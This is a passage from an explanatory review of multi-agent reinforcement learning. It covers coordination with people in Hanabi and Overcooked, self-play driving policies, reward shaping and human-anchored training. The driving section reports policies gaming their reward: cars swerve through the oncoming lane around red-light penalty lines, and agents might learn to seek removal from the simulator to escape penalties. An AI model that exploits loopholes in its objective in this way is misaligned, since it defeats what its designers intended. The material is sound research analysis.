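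The self-play and population agents scored very well with their own copies. With the stand-in, they struggled to match a clone that imitated people, while the agent trained with a clone did much better. The stand-in's mistakes explain part of the drop. But an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored far higher, so the self-play agents could have scored more even with this partner.

Carroll and colleagues then tested the agents with 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent earned significantly more than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). It did better than both on three layouts and about as well as the better of them on the other two layouts.

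The failures were often simple. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, so it waited there for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play and population agents expected players to move around the ring in a particular direction for each part of the job, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

The gap between the agents was smaller with people than with the stand-in, probably because people adapted. In one cramped kitchen, they learned to stay out of the corner the agent always carried its soup through. The team's score doesn't show whether the person or the agent adapted.

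The clone may have helped only because it behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, in which case any varied partner would have worked as well. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because the population agents had also trained with several partners and still failed. But agents that train together can settle on the same conventions, so their population may not have been very varied.

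### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' Other-Play, which trains a policy with randomly relabelled versions of its partner, needs no human data, only a list of the game's symmetries. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of swapping the five colours. In every training game, each player sees the colours under its own random relabelling. The policy therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right],$$

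where $J$ is the team's expected return and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. In the lever game, this objective favours the odd lever, the only one that relabelling leaves in place.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to a strong self-play method called SAD. SAD agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but 2.52 in *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Training SAD agents to predict which of their cards were playable instead raised it to 17.65, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

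Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, including points from games in which they lost all their lives. That happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. When different people played the same deck with each agent, the score with Other-Play was higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three.

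The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Good cross-play with such similar agents is evidently weak evidence of how well an agent will play with people.

Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on the listed symmetries. One of its agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours doesn't affect this rule, but a person would have no reason to guess it.

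### Off-belief learning

In self-play, a hint means whatever the partner does in response to it, and that response depends on how the agent uses the hint. Because of this circularity, almost any code can sustain itself. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes the circularity by holding fixed how agents interpret past actions.

1. Choose a base policy $\pi_0$. For the first level, this policy acts at random.
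2. Train a model to estimate the hidden cards from everything a player has seen, on the assumption that $\pi_0$ chose all past actions.
3. On each turn, draw a possible hand from this model and simulate what happens next if both players follow the new policy, $\pi_1$.
4. Train $\pi_1$ to favour the actions that do best in these simulations.
5. For the next level, use $\pi_1$ as the base policy and repeat.

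The value of a position to player $i$ is

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right].$$

Here $\tau^i$ is what the player has seen and done, $\tau$ is a possible full history, including the hidden cards, and $B_{\pi_0}$ gives the probability of each history if everyone had followed $\pi_0$. A random player's hint still truthfully shows which cards are green, but the choice of hint carries almost no further meaning. A level 1 player therefore uses only the literal content of hints. A level 2 player assumes that its partner gives hints as a level 1 player would, and so on.

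In a small game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Self-play agents learned to use the light, but in about half the runs "on" meant cat and in the rest it meant dog. Pairs from different runs therefore scored either 10 or −10. Off-belief agents removed the barrier and earned 5 points with every partner.

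Hu and colleagues proved that off-belief learning produces exactly one new policy from each base policy, once the designer has fixed how much randomness the policy uses. Separate training runs from the same base policy should therefore produce the same result. But the proof requires players to take turns. In a game with simultaneous moves, like the road game, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either side of the road.

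The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. In the last column, each agent is paired with a clone trained on games from an online platform, and games in which the team loses all its lives count as zero.

| Method | With its own copy | With separately trained agents | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
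| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores almost 21 points with practically no conventions. The higher levels add conventions in the same order in every training run, so scores rise while agents from different runs remain compatible. Most of the improvement in play with the clone comes by level 2.

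### Training with many kinds of partner

*Fictitious Co-Play*, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, accepts that partners will have different conventions and trains an agent to cope with them. The designer first trains several agents separately by self-play, saving copies at different stages so that the pool includes beginners as well as experts. A new agent then trains with partners drawn from this fixed pool $\mathcal{P}$, and learns

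$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi')\right].$$

The new agent doesn't know which partner it has, so it has to work this out from the partner's behaviour.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes Fictitious Co-Play as effective with people in Overcooked. This makes it more plausible that varied partners explain some of the benefit Carroll and colleagues got from their clone.

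The partners in such a pool never change their conventions, so the new agent learns to always follow theirs. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) adds partners that can adapt, but only to some of the conventions. It groups self-play agents by convention, based on which agents score well together, then trains adaptive partners on different subsets of these conventions. The final agent trains with both fixed and adaptive partners, so it benefits from finding out whether a partner can switch to a better convention.

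Sriraman and colleagues tested this in a game where two players try to choose the same action in each of 20 rounds, and some actions pay more than others. When its partner stuck to the worst convention, the ConventionPlay agent tried other actions for three to six rounds before adopting that convention, compared with one to three for most other methods. This lowered its score only slightly with fixed partners, where it had a normalised score of 36.6, against 37.4 for Fictitious Co-Play. With adaptive partners, it scored 52.6, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 24.0.

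In a simulated manufacturing task with adaptive partners, Fictitious Co-Play scored 14.5 and ConventionPlay scored 53.7. Sriraman and colleagues attribute the poor results of existing methods to deadlock, in which each agent waits for the other to commit. All the partners in these tests were programs. A person might be slower to see why a partner keeps doing something different, or might find it annoying.

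### What people think of their partners

How much people like an agent can differ a lot from how well they score with it. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reports that a 2021 study led by Siu found that people preferred rule-based Hanabi partners to a learned partner, an Other-Play agent, despite similar scores.

The 2025 study covered more agents and 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were, and then rated each as a teammate. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people don't dislike all learned partners. The Other-Play agent was rated about as low as SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions. Any-Play, whose training resembles Fictitious Co-Play, also got a low rating. Yet Other-Play and Any-Play had the best average scores when Siu and colleagues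 paired them with a wide range of other programs.

When an agent that moved at random was left out, people's average score with an agent had a correlation of only 0.20 with their rating of it, which explains about 4% of the variation in ratings. The agent's average score with unrelated programs had a correlation of 0.05 with people's ratings, which could easily be chance.

Obvious mistakes seem to matter more than these figures suggest. Players could press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. In 43% of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, the agent had enough information to identify the card as unplayable, although agents rarely made such plays with other programs. Agents that more often discarded a card they had enough information to identify as playable also got lower ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that an agent can lose its partner's trust by making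 a move that is good in the long run if the partner can't see the reason for it.

### The convention gap

A drop in score shows that two players' conventions clash, but it doesn't show which conventions they use. Fukushima and colleagues proposed a more direct measure. Suppose hints have told a player that a card is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5, and that eight unseen cards fit this description. If three of the eight would fit on the stacks, the card has a 5/8 chance of failing, going only by the literal hints and the visible cards. The *convention gap* is the average of these predicted chances $\hat{p}_i$ over $N$ plays, minus the share of plays that actually failed:

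$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if play $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. With a fair shuffle and no outside information, the gap averages zero if the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. A positive gap means that players succeed more often than the literal information can explain. It doesn't prove that they have agreed on a convention, because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards also produces one.

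In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal's *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* used this measure to compare off-belief agents with 155 people who had played 425 games on hanab.live. The agents played with copies of themselves.

| Players | Predicted failures (%) | Actual failures (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4 | 3.0 | 12.40 |
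| Level 3 | 19.1 | 2.2 | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3 | 2.5 | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 21.68 |
| People | 31.4 | 5.3 | 26.16 |

The higher levels play cards that look riskier than the ones level 1 plays but fail less often. Three quarters of level 5's gap comes from its habit of playing a card immediately after a colour hint points to it. People do this too, with almost the same gap.

The clearest difference involves hints about other cards. In a convention that players call the *finesse*, a player hints about one card to get their partner to play a different one. On 193 occasions, people played a card that no hint had pointed to, right after a colour hint about another card. Based on literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Across all plays that followed a colour hint about another card, the gap between expected and actual failure rates was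 61.3 percentage points for people and 13.7 for level 5. Level 5 also made such plays about a tenth as often. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning can't easily express this convention, because each level interprets a hint as the level below would have meant it.

A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Level 5 averaged 24.16 points, while the human games averaged 18.52. The people in this sample were also unusual, because the website's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. Even pairs of near-strangers had a gap of 22.1 points. They could coordinate because they had learned the same system beforehand. Their play therefore doesn't show what untrained people would do.

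Conventions can hurt when a partner doesn't share them. Level 1 averaged 21.09 points with a copy of itself but only 19.33 with level 5, although level 5 is the stronger player. When level 5 played a card right after level 1 had given a colour hint about it, the play failed 13.3% of the time, versus about 1% when its partner was another level 5 agent.

Something similar may happen to people. Fukushima and colleagues looked at older games between 228 people and three rule-based programs. When these people played a card that no hint had pointed to, it failed 84.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 72.2%. In the games between people, such cards failed 22.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 68.5%. The two groups were made up of different people, so differences in experience may explain some of this contrast.

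When the same people played with more than one program, their gap still depended on which program they played with. It was 16 to 20 points larger with the two programs that chose hints by reasoning about what the person would do than with the one that didn't.

### How far can a clone replace a person?

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use clones of human players instead. Self-play agents did worse than Other-Play agents with the Hanabi clone, as they did with the board game club. Off-belief agents did well with the clone, and people later rated them highly. Clones therefore seem useful for ruling out agents that fail with any partner that plays roughly like a person.

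Clones of human players are less reliable for rare conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 human games and paired it with level 5, because the clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself. The clone learned the common response to a colour hint, with a gap of 59.9 points when the hinted card was its newest. After a colour hint about a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. It had learned to play cards that no hint had pointed to, but not when to do so. When it played a newest card that no hint had pointed to, the play failed 95.5% of the time.

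This comparison is somewhat unfair to the clone, because level 5 rarely uses the finesse and a real player might have misread it too. More data may also help, since a clone of level 5 became steadily more accurate as its training data grew from 1,858 games to 20,000. Fukushima and Puphal did not test the clones from one recent Hanabi benchmark, which were trained on 147,621 human games and then trained further.

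A clone also has a fixed policy, while people learn during a game. Recent Overcooked studies give people very different amounts of time to learn. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested its agents with clones and with 40 people, who played 60-second games, and reports that its method worked well with both. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), people played for four minutes, partly so that the researchers could see how well the agents adapted within a game. A clone is likely to be a better substitute for a person in the shorter games, where people have less time to change how they play.

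Testing an agent with a clone also doesn't show what people think of working with it. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play with six kinds of agent and rate, among other things, how often each one got in their way and how frustrating it was.

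## What do agents do when the reward leaves out part of what was wanted?

In Overcooked and Hanabi, the score covers everything the players are trying to achieve. Nobody has written a reward that covers everything people expect of a driver, so self-play drivers also fail in ways unrelated to conventions. In the University of Tartu study where cars swerved around red lights, Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of the failures and traced their causes.

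### How the Tartu drivers trained

The researchers hope to put their policy in a real car in Tartu, so they trained it on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Each training episode uses a 200-metre square of this map, where the simulator places 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses. A tenth start parked and the rest start driving along their lanes. Each has up to eight waypoints to pass, about five seconds apart at the speed limit. Up to 48 more vehicles stand at the roadside, and pedestrians cross along fixed paths, at crosswalks and elsewhere. Traffic lights are off in half the episodes. In the others they change at random, and no colour lasts more than ten seconds.

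The table lists the rewards. Speed $v$ is in metres per second, and a step is a tenth of a second. The simulator draws the weight $C$ at random, separately for each vehicle and row.

| What the vehicle does | Reward | Range of $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Passes close to a waypoint | 0.25 | – |
| Hits another vehicle | $-C(1 + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Hits the edge of the road | $-C(1 + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Crosses the line at a red light | $-C$ | 0 to 1 |
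| Accelerates, brakes or corners at more than 3 m/s² | $-C$ per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Drives near the centre of its lane | Small bonus, or a penalty further out | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Faces against the direction of its lane | About $-C$ per step at most | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moves along its lane at 2.5 m/s or more | 0.00025 per step at most | – |

A vehicle with a low collision weight is penalized little for crashing, so the random weights produce both careful and reckless drivers. The same policy controls every vehicle, and it receives that vehicle's weights as an input but not the other vehicles' weights. For the tests, the researchers set every weight to its maximum, which should produce a careful driver. They trained two networks, and most of the results below come from the better-studied one, a Transformer with 638,000 parameters that practised for the equivalent of 57 years.

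### A loophole at red lights

In the driving simulator CARLA, the penalty line at a red light covers only the entering lane, and some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and estimated that about 16% of them were this exploit.

The penalty for facing the wrong way is too small to discourage many of the training vehicles from swerving into the oncoming lane at a red light. At the highest penalty weight, a car loses 0.25 for each second in that lane, as much as it earns from a waypoint, if the simulator compares the car's heading with the lane's direction. Waiting five seconds at the light delays all later waypoints by five seconds, which loses the car roughly one waypoint. For a car with the highest weight, a one-second swerve therefore reduces the reward about as much as waiting does. But half of the training vehicles have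 a weight below 0.0025 and lose less than 0.025 for the same swerve. If such a vehicle also has a high red-light weight, swerving is the best way to earn the reward as written.

Sisask and colleagues propose adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car came from. This would penalize the behavior the designers actually wanted to prevent.

### A test with different rules

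In the other 84% of the violations, the cars had crossed the line before the light turned red. CARLA still records a violation if a car has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. The training simulator has no such rule, so these cars were following the rule they had trained on, not exploiting anything.

Stop signs caused a similar confusion. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop lines from yield lines, and since yield signs are much more common in the city, the researchers treated them all as yield lines. They did not want cars to stop at an empty junction, and the reward had no penalty for crossing the line. CARLA, however, requires cars to stop at stop signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. Only the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, were dangerous.

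The simulator's physics can also differ from the test's. In early experiments, cars took sharp curves at speeds that would be impossible on a real road. As with the ramps in hide-and-seek, the flaw was in the simulator. The researchers fixed it by limiting friction, so a car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide. They also varied how strongly each car responds to steering and acceleration, by up to 10% either way. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently.

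These cases show why a raw count of violations is a poor guide to what needs fixing. A new penalty at red lights would address the loophole, but changing the training rule to match the test would remove far more of the recorded violations.

### Rules that the reward never mentions

Other failures occur because the reward is missing a term. Sisask and colleagues tested whether the policy had learned right of way by building 63 scenes on the Tartu map in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. The side road had a stop line, so the car on it should have given way every time.

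No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and ran the scenes again. The result changed in only one scene, where the car on the side road now gave way. The policy had learned to determine who goes first without using the stop lines that determine it for human drivers.

This reward is underspecified by the definitions used earlier. The cars need some rule for taking turns, but the reward does not favor the legal one, because both cars get through the junction whichever goes first. The missing term would be hard to add because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to determine whether a car has yielded at a line.

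The reward has no term for giving way to pedestrians, but the car sometimes did so anyway. In 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39%. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the researchers counted the car as yielding in 85% of scenes, but it stopped in only 14%. In 71% it drove over the crosswalk behind the pedestrian, and in the other 15% it drove across in front.

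The 85% figure counts passing behind a pedestrian as yielding, which is generous. The reward favours this behaviour because it avoids a collision and keeps the car moving. The pedestrians in training followed fixed paths and never reacted to cars, so the policy could not learn that a close pass might make a person jump back. It also receives no label that distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles, so it would have to infer the difference from size and speed. The missing reward term is easier to write in this case, and the researchers suggest a penalty for driving past people who are waiting to cross.

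Agents sometimes follow a rule even when the reward has no term for it. In 128 scenes where a car started in the wrong lane for its next turn, the policy turned from the wrong lane only once. The reward has no penalty for doing so, but the car has to pass within a few metres of each waypoint on a legal route, so other terms already favour the correct lane. The policy still changed lanes only one to three seconds before most left turns, though it moved over almost immediately before about 90% of right turns.

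A more recent paper, *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap in its reward. It trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together by self-play. Pedestrians are penalized for walking on the road outside a crosswalk, and cars are penalized double for hitting a pedestrian. The policy receives traffic signals as input, but the published list of rewards has no term for red lights or stop lines. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not learn to follow traffic rules that the reward leaves out.

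SHRED closes one loophole in advance. When an agent reaches a place from which the simulator cannot find it a new goal, SHRED leaves it in the scene and tells it that it has no goal. Removing the agent would be simpler, but it would also end all future penalties, so agents might learn to seek removal.

### How copies hide each other's faults

There were no collisions in the 63 junction scenes, even though the cars mostly ignored the legal right-of-way order. Each car was interacting with a copy of its own policy, which had learned to accommodate this kind of driving.

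Suppose a driving policy gains 0.1 in reward from the time it saves by cutting in front of another car, and loses 1 if the cars crash. If the other driver is a copy of the policy that brakes 99.9% of the time, the expected reward for cutting in is $0.1 - 0.001 = 0.099$, so training encourages it. If the other driver is a stranger who brakes only 80% of the time, the expected reward is $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$. As the copies get better at avoiding crashes, the policy receives fewer of the penalties that would have taught it to stop cutting in.

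Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policy relies too heavily on other drivers' cooperation. They also tested it on recorded traffic scenes in a simulator called Waymax, where a simple formula controls the other cars. Of 56 failures they examined there, 11% happened because the policy's car entered another car's lane and the other car hit it. In CARLA, another simulator, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved out of the way.

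Reckless drivers in training should have made the policy more cautious, and they did cause many of the crashes. With collision weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1, about 19% of pairs include at least one vehicle with a weight below 0.1, yet such pairs accounted for 49% of collisions near the end of training. The other vehicle's weight made little difference, which suggests to the researchers that avoiding a collision requires both drivers. But even a reckless vehicle uses the same network and sees the same things as the others, so they can still partly predict its behaviour.

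Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, addressed this problem in Gigaflow, the system that the Tartu study set out to reproduce. Up to 5% of Gigaflow's vehicles occasionally cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. These vehicles behave normally until the fault occurs, so the policy cannot rely on any other vehicle to cooperate. The program discards the faulty vehicles' experience so that the policy does not learn to drive like them.

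Unlike random faults, an adversary is an opponent trained to make the policy's return as low as possible, so it targets the situations in which relying on cooperation lowers the return most. Against the car that cuts in, it would learn not to brake. The designer has to restrict the adversary's actions, because if it can ram other cars, it will cause crashes that no driver could avoid, and those crashes reveal little about the policy.

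An adversary is also limited in what it can find. If it measures success by the policy's reward, it can expose a swerve into the oncoming lane by meeting the car there, because the crash lowers that reward. It has no incentive to expose driving close behind pedestrians or taking another driver's right of way, because neither lowers the reward. Someone who knows what the reward omits has to look for those faults, as Sisask and colleagues did with their hand-built scenes.

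### Why did Gigaflow run so few red lights?

Gigaflow's drivers almost never ran red lights in CARLA. This puzzled Sisask and colleagues because, as far as they know, Gigaflow's traffic lights and red-light penalty worked much like their own. The table compares the two systems' red-light violation rates on three sets of routes.

| Routes | Tartu Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard | 2.20 | 0.01 |
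| LAV | 3.66 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 2.82 | 0.04 |

Scale may be part of the explanation, but it shouldn't remove a loophole by itself. Gigaflow has about six million parameters, roughly ten times as many as the Tartu network, although half of them are in a separate value network that does no driving. It also trained on 9,500 years of driving. If swerving around the line earns more reward, a larger network with more practice should get better at it.

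Scale could help if swerving doesn't increase the reward at the weights used in the test. By the rough calculation above, a car with the highest weights gains little or nothing from swerving, while many training cars with low weights gain a lot. A small network might learn to swerve in general without learning which weights make it worthwhile, and a larger or longer-trained one might learn to swerve only when it increases the reward. Varying the wrong-way weight at test time would check this. If the cars swerve equally often at every setting, the network has not learned the distinction.

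At the highest weights and 10 metres per second, the wrong-way penalty is about 0.28 per second in Gigaflow and about 0.25 in the Tartu version. A stronger penalty therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, although Gigaflow's increases with speed and the Tartu one does not. Gigaflow also gives a larger reward for reaching a goal, which could more easily make up for any reward its drivers lose by taking the detour.

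Swerving explains little of the gap. If swerves made up 16% of violations on the Leaderboard routes, removing them would lower the Tartu rate from 2.20 to about 1.85, still far above Gigaflow's 0.01. The bigger question is why Gigaflow's cars were not caught in the junction by a changing light, even though their reward also penalised only crossing the line.

Training on the right maps may explain part of the difference. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policy had no training on those junctions before the test. The lines may also have been in different places, or the two simulators may have applied the penalty differently. The published description of Gigaflow isn't enough to tell, and it is inconsistent even about stop signs. The main text includes a penalty for running them, but the detailed list has only a red-light penalty. Training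 the Tartu network on Gigaflow's maps, with nothing else changed, would show how much the maps matter. Until somebody does this, the comparison is weak evidence that larger models overcome the problems caused by badly written rewards.

### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Designers usually respond to a sparse or incomplete reward by adding to it. *Reward shaping* means giving extra rewards that guide learning, such as the ones OpenAI Five received for gold. A poorly designed bonus can create a new loophole. If a car earns a reward of 1 whenever it gets closer to its destination and loses nothing by moving away, it can earn more by driving back and forth than by arriving.

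In 1999 Ng and colleagues proved that one form of bonus avoids this. The designer assigns each state $s$ a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising the state is. As *SAT-MARL* (2020), a study of shaping for teams of agents, sets it out, a move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, and states near the destination have a potential of 10 while all others have 0. Driving into the area gives a reward of $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$. Driving out again gives a reward of −10, which is discounted to −9.5 because it comes one step later, so the total reward for the round trip is zero.

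The same cancellation happens on every route. Over an endless run, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because each later potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the potential of the starting state is left, and no policy can change where it starts. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and the policies that were optimal before are still optimal. If episodes can end, the final state must have a potential of 0 for this to hold.

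The discount factor in the bonus also has to match the one used in learning. *SAT-MARL* used 1 in the bonus and 0.95 in learning for most of its experiments. In the example above, each round trip would then earn $10 - 9.5 = 0.5$, which would reopen the loophole, but the study found that the mismatch had a negligible effect in practice.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the theory to several agents. When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Shaping shifts the return of every policy in that problem equally, so the agent's best responses stay the same. If this is true of every agent, the Nash equilibria also stay the same, even if each agent has a different potential.

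*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) later proved that any other form of bonus can change the equilibria of some game. *ARMS* (2026) proves that some other replacement rewards are safe in deterministic games if they rank outcomes in the same order as the original reward. Preserving the order is not enough when players randomise, because the sizes of the payoffs determine how often each action should be played.

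The guarantee also means that potential-based shaping cannot repair the Tartu reward. If swerving around a red light is optimal before shaping, it is still optimal afterwards, and if both orders of crossing at a junction are equilibria, both remain equilibria. To remove a loophole or add a missing rule, the designer has to change which policies are best, and no theorem guarantees that such a change will be free of side effects.

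### The same equilibria, but a different outcome

With several agents, potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged but can influence which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko explain this by the equivalence between shaping and a change in the learner's starting point. A Q-learner keeps a table of expected returns for each action in each state, and shaping has the same effect on learning as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial entries for state $s$.

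In the road game, the side that learners settle on depends on where they start. Suppose that cars first move to one side and then meet, and that the designer gives the right-hand side a higher potential. Each learner then starts out as if it had a higher value estimate for being on the right, so both tend to move there, find that it works and stay. Driving on the left is still an equilibrium, and learners that started there would have no reason to switch, but these learners are unlikely to reach it.

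Reward shaping can help or hurt agents that learn together. In the stag hunt, a potential that favours approaching the stag makes both players more likely to learn to hunt together, while one that favours the hares makes the worse outcome more likely. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, report that shaping can significantly improve the agents' final performance, while *SAT-MARL* notes that it can raise or lower performance. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) says that a fixed shaping function may lead agents to less desirable equilibria, and proposes adjusting the function based on the outcome it produces.

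A designer who knows how people drive could use reward shaping to lead a policy towards the human equilibrium. This is easy when the convention is which side of the road to drive on. For junctions, the designer would need a potential function that reflects how drivers judge who should go first. The Tartu researchers could not write even a general test for whether a car had yielded.

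## How much human data keeps self-play close to human behaviour?

Yielding is hard to define in a reward, but recordings of human drivers contain many examples of it. A designer can use these recordings to pull self-play towards conventions nobody has managed to write down, and this can take surprisingly little data.

### Twenty observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) gave an early demonstration in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. In their traffic game, ten agents on a grid earned 1 point for each destination they reached and lost 5 for hitting each other. Over 20 training runs, self-play produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right, and an agent that had learned one did badly among agents that had learned the other.

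Lerer and Peysakhovich then added a term to training that rewards a policy for giving high probability to actions recorded from the group it will join. Twenty recorded actions, two per agent, were enough for the trained policy to drive on that group's side of the road. Imitating the same 20 actions without self-play did not produce a good driver. Self-play taught the agents how to drive, so the recordings only had to show which convention to use.

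Recordings can also lead training to an equilibrium that self-play misses. In a version of the stag hunt where no self-play run learned to hunt, agents given a moderate number of recorded actions from hunters often did.

These groups were other programs, and the method assumes that the group already plays an equilibrium. Forcing agents to match data can also create equilibria that the original game lacks. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn one point for each other player who makes the same choice. Normally they all settle on A or all on B. If a rule forces one player to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of the four would gain by switching. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore suggest fading out the extra term during training, although a constant weight seemed to cause no trouble in their experiments.

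### Reward minus a penalty

Later methods replace the recorded actions with an *anchor policy* $\tau$, a fixed policy cloned from people. An anchor gives probabilities in every situation, including ones that the recordings don't contain. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, have each agent maximise

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

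The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the agent plays exactly like the anchor and grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely choose. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent will give up to stay close to human play.

To find the best policy, hold the other players fixed and let $Q(a)$ be the average reward for action $a$. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another changes nothing, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ has the same value $c$ for every action:

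$$Q(a) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} + 1\right) = c.$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

The agent starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the action's reward. Suppose people at a junction wait 90% of the time and go 10%, and going earns 0.2 more reward than waiting. The agent's odds of going are then $\tfrac{1}{9}e^{0.2/\lambda}$.

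| $\lambda$ | Probability of going |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 86% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% |

If going and waiting were worth the same, the exponential factors would cancel and the agent would copy people exactly at any $\lambda$ above zero. An anchor therefore has the most influence where actions earn the same reward, which is also where self-play produces arbitrary conventions.

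In the road game, the reward for keeping right depends on what the other driver does. With an anchor that keeps right 90% of the time and $\lambda$ set to 0.1, keeping left is still an equilibrium. But self-play reaches it only if the policy starts out keeping right less than about 36% of the time, compared with 50% without the anchor. A policy that starts by choosing at random therefore learns to keep right almost always, more often than the anchor does. If $\lambda$ is above about 0.18, the left-keeping equilibrium disappears.

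### Stronger and more human at once

Jacob and colleagues built this rule into a search procedure called piKL. Before each turn of Diplomacy, the program takes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player and simulates many rounds of choosing among them. In round $t$, as Bakhtin and colleagues write it in their 2022 paper, each player's policy is

$$\pi_i^t(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda\log\tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right),$$

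where $Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average reward that $a$ would have earned in the earlier rounds. The number $\kappa$ adds randomness at first and shrinks towards zero, which leaves the formula derived above.

Some values of $\lambda$ improved strength with little or no loss of human-likeness. With $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted the orders in human games about as accurately as the clone did, and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing against six copies of it. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% on score and 6% on accuracy. DORA, the agent that learned Diplomacy without human games, predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

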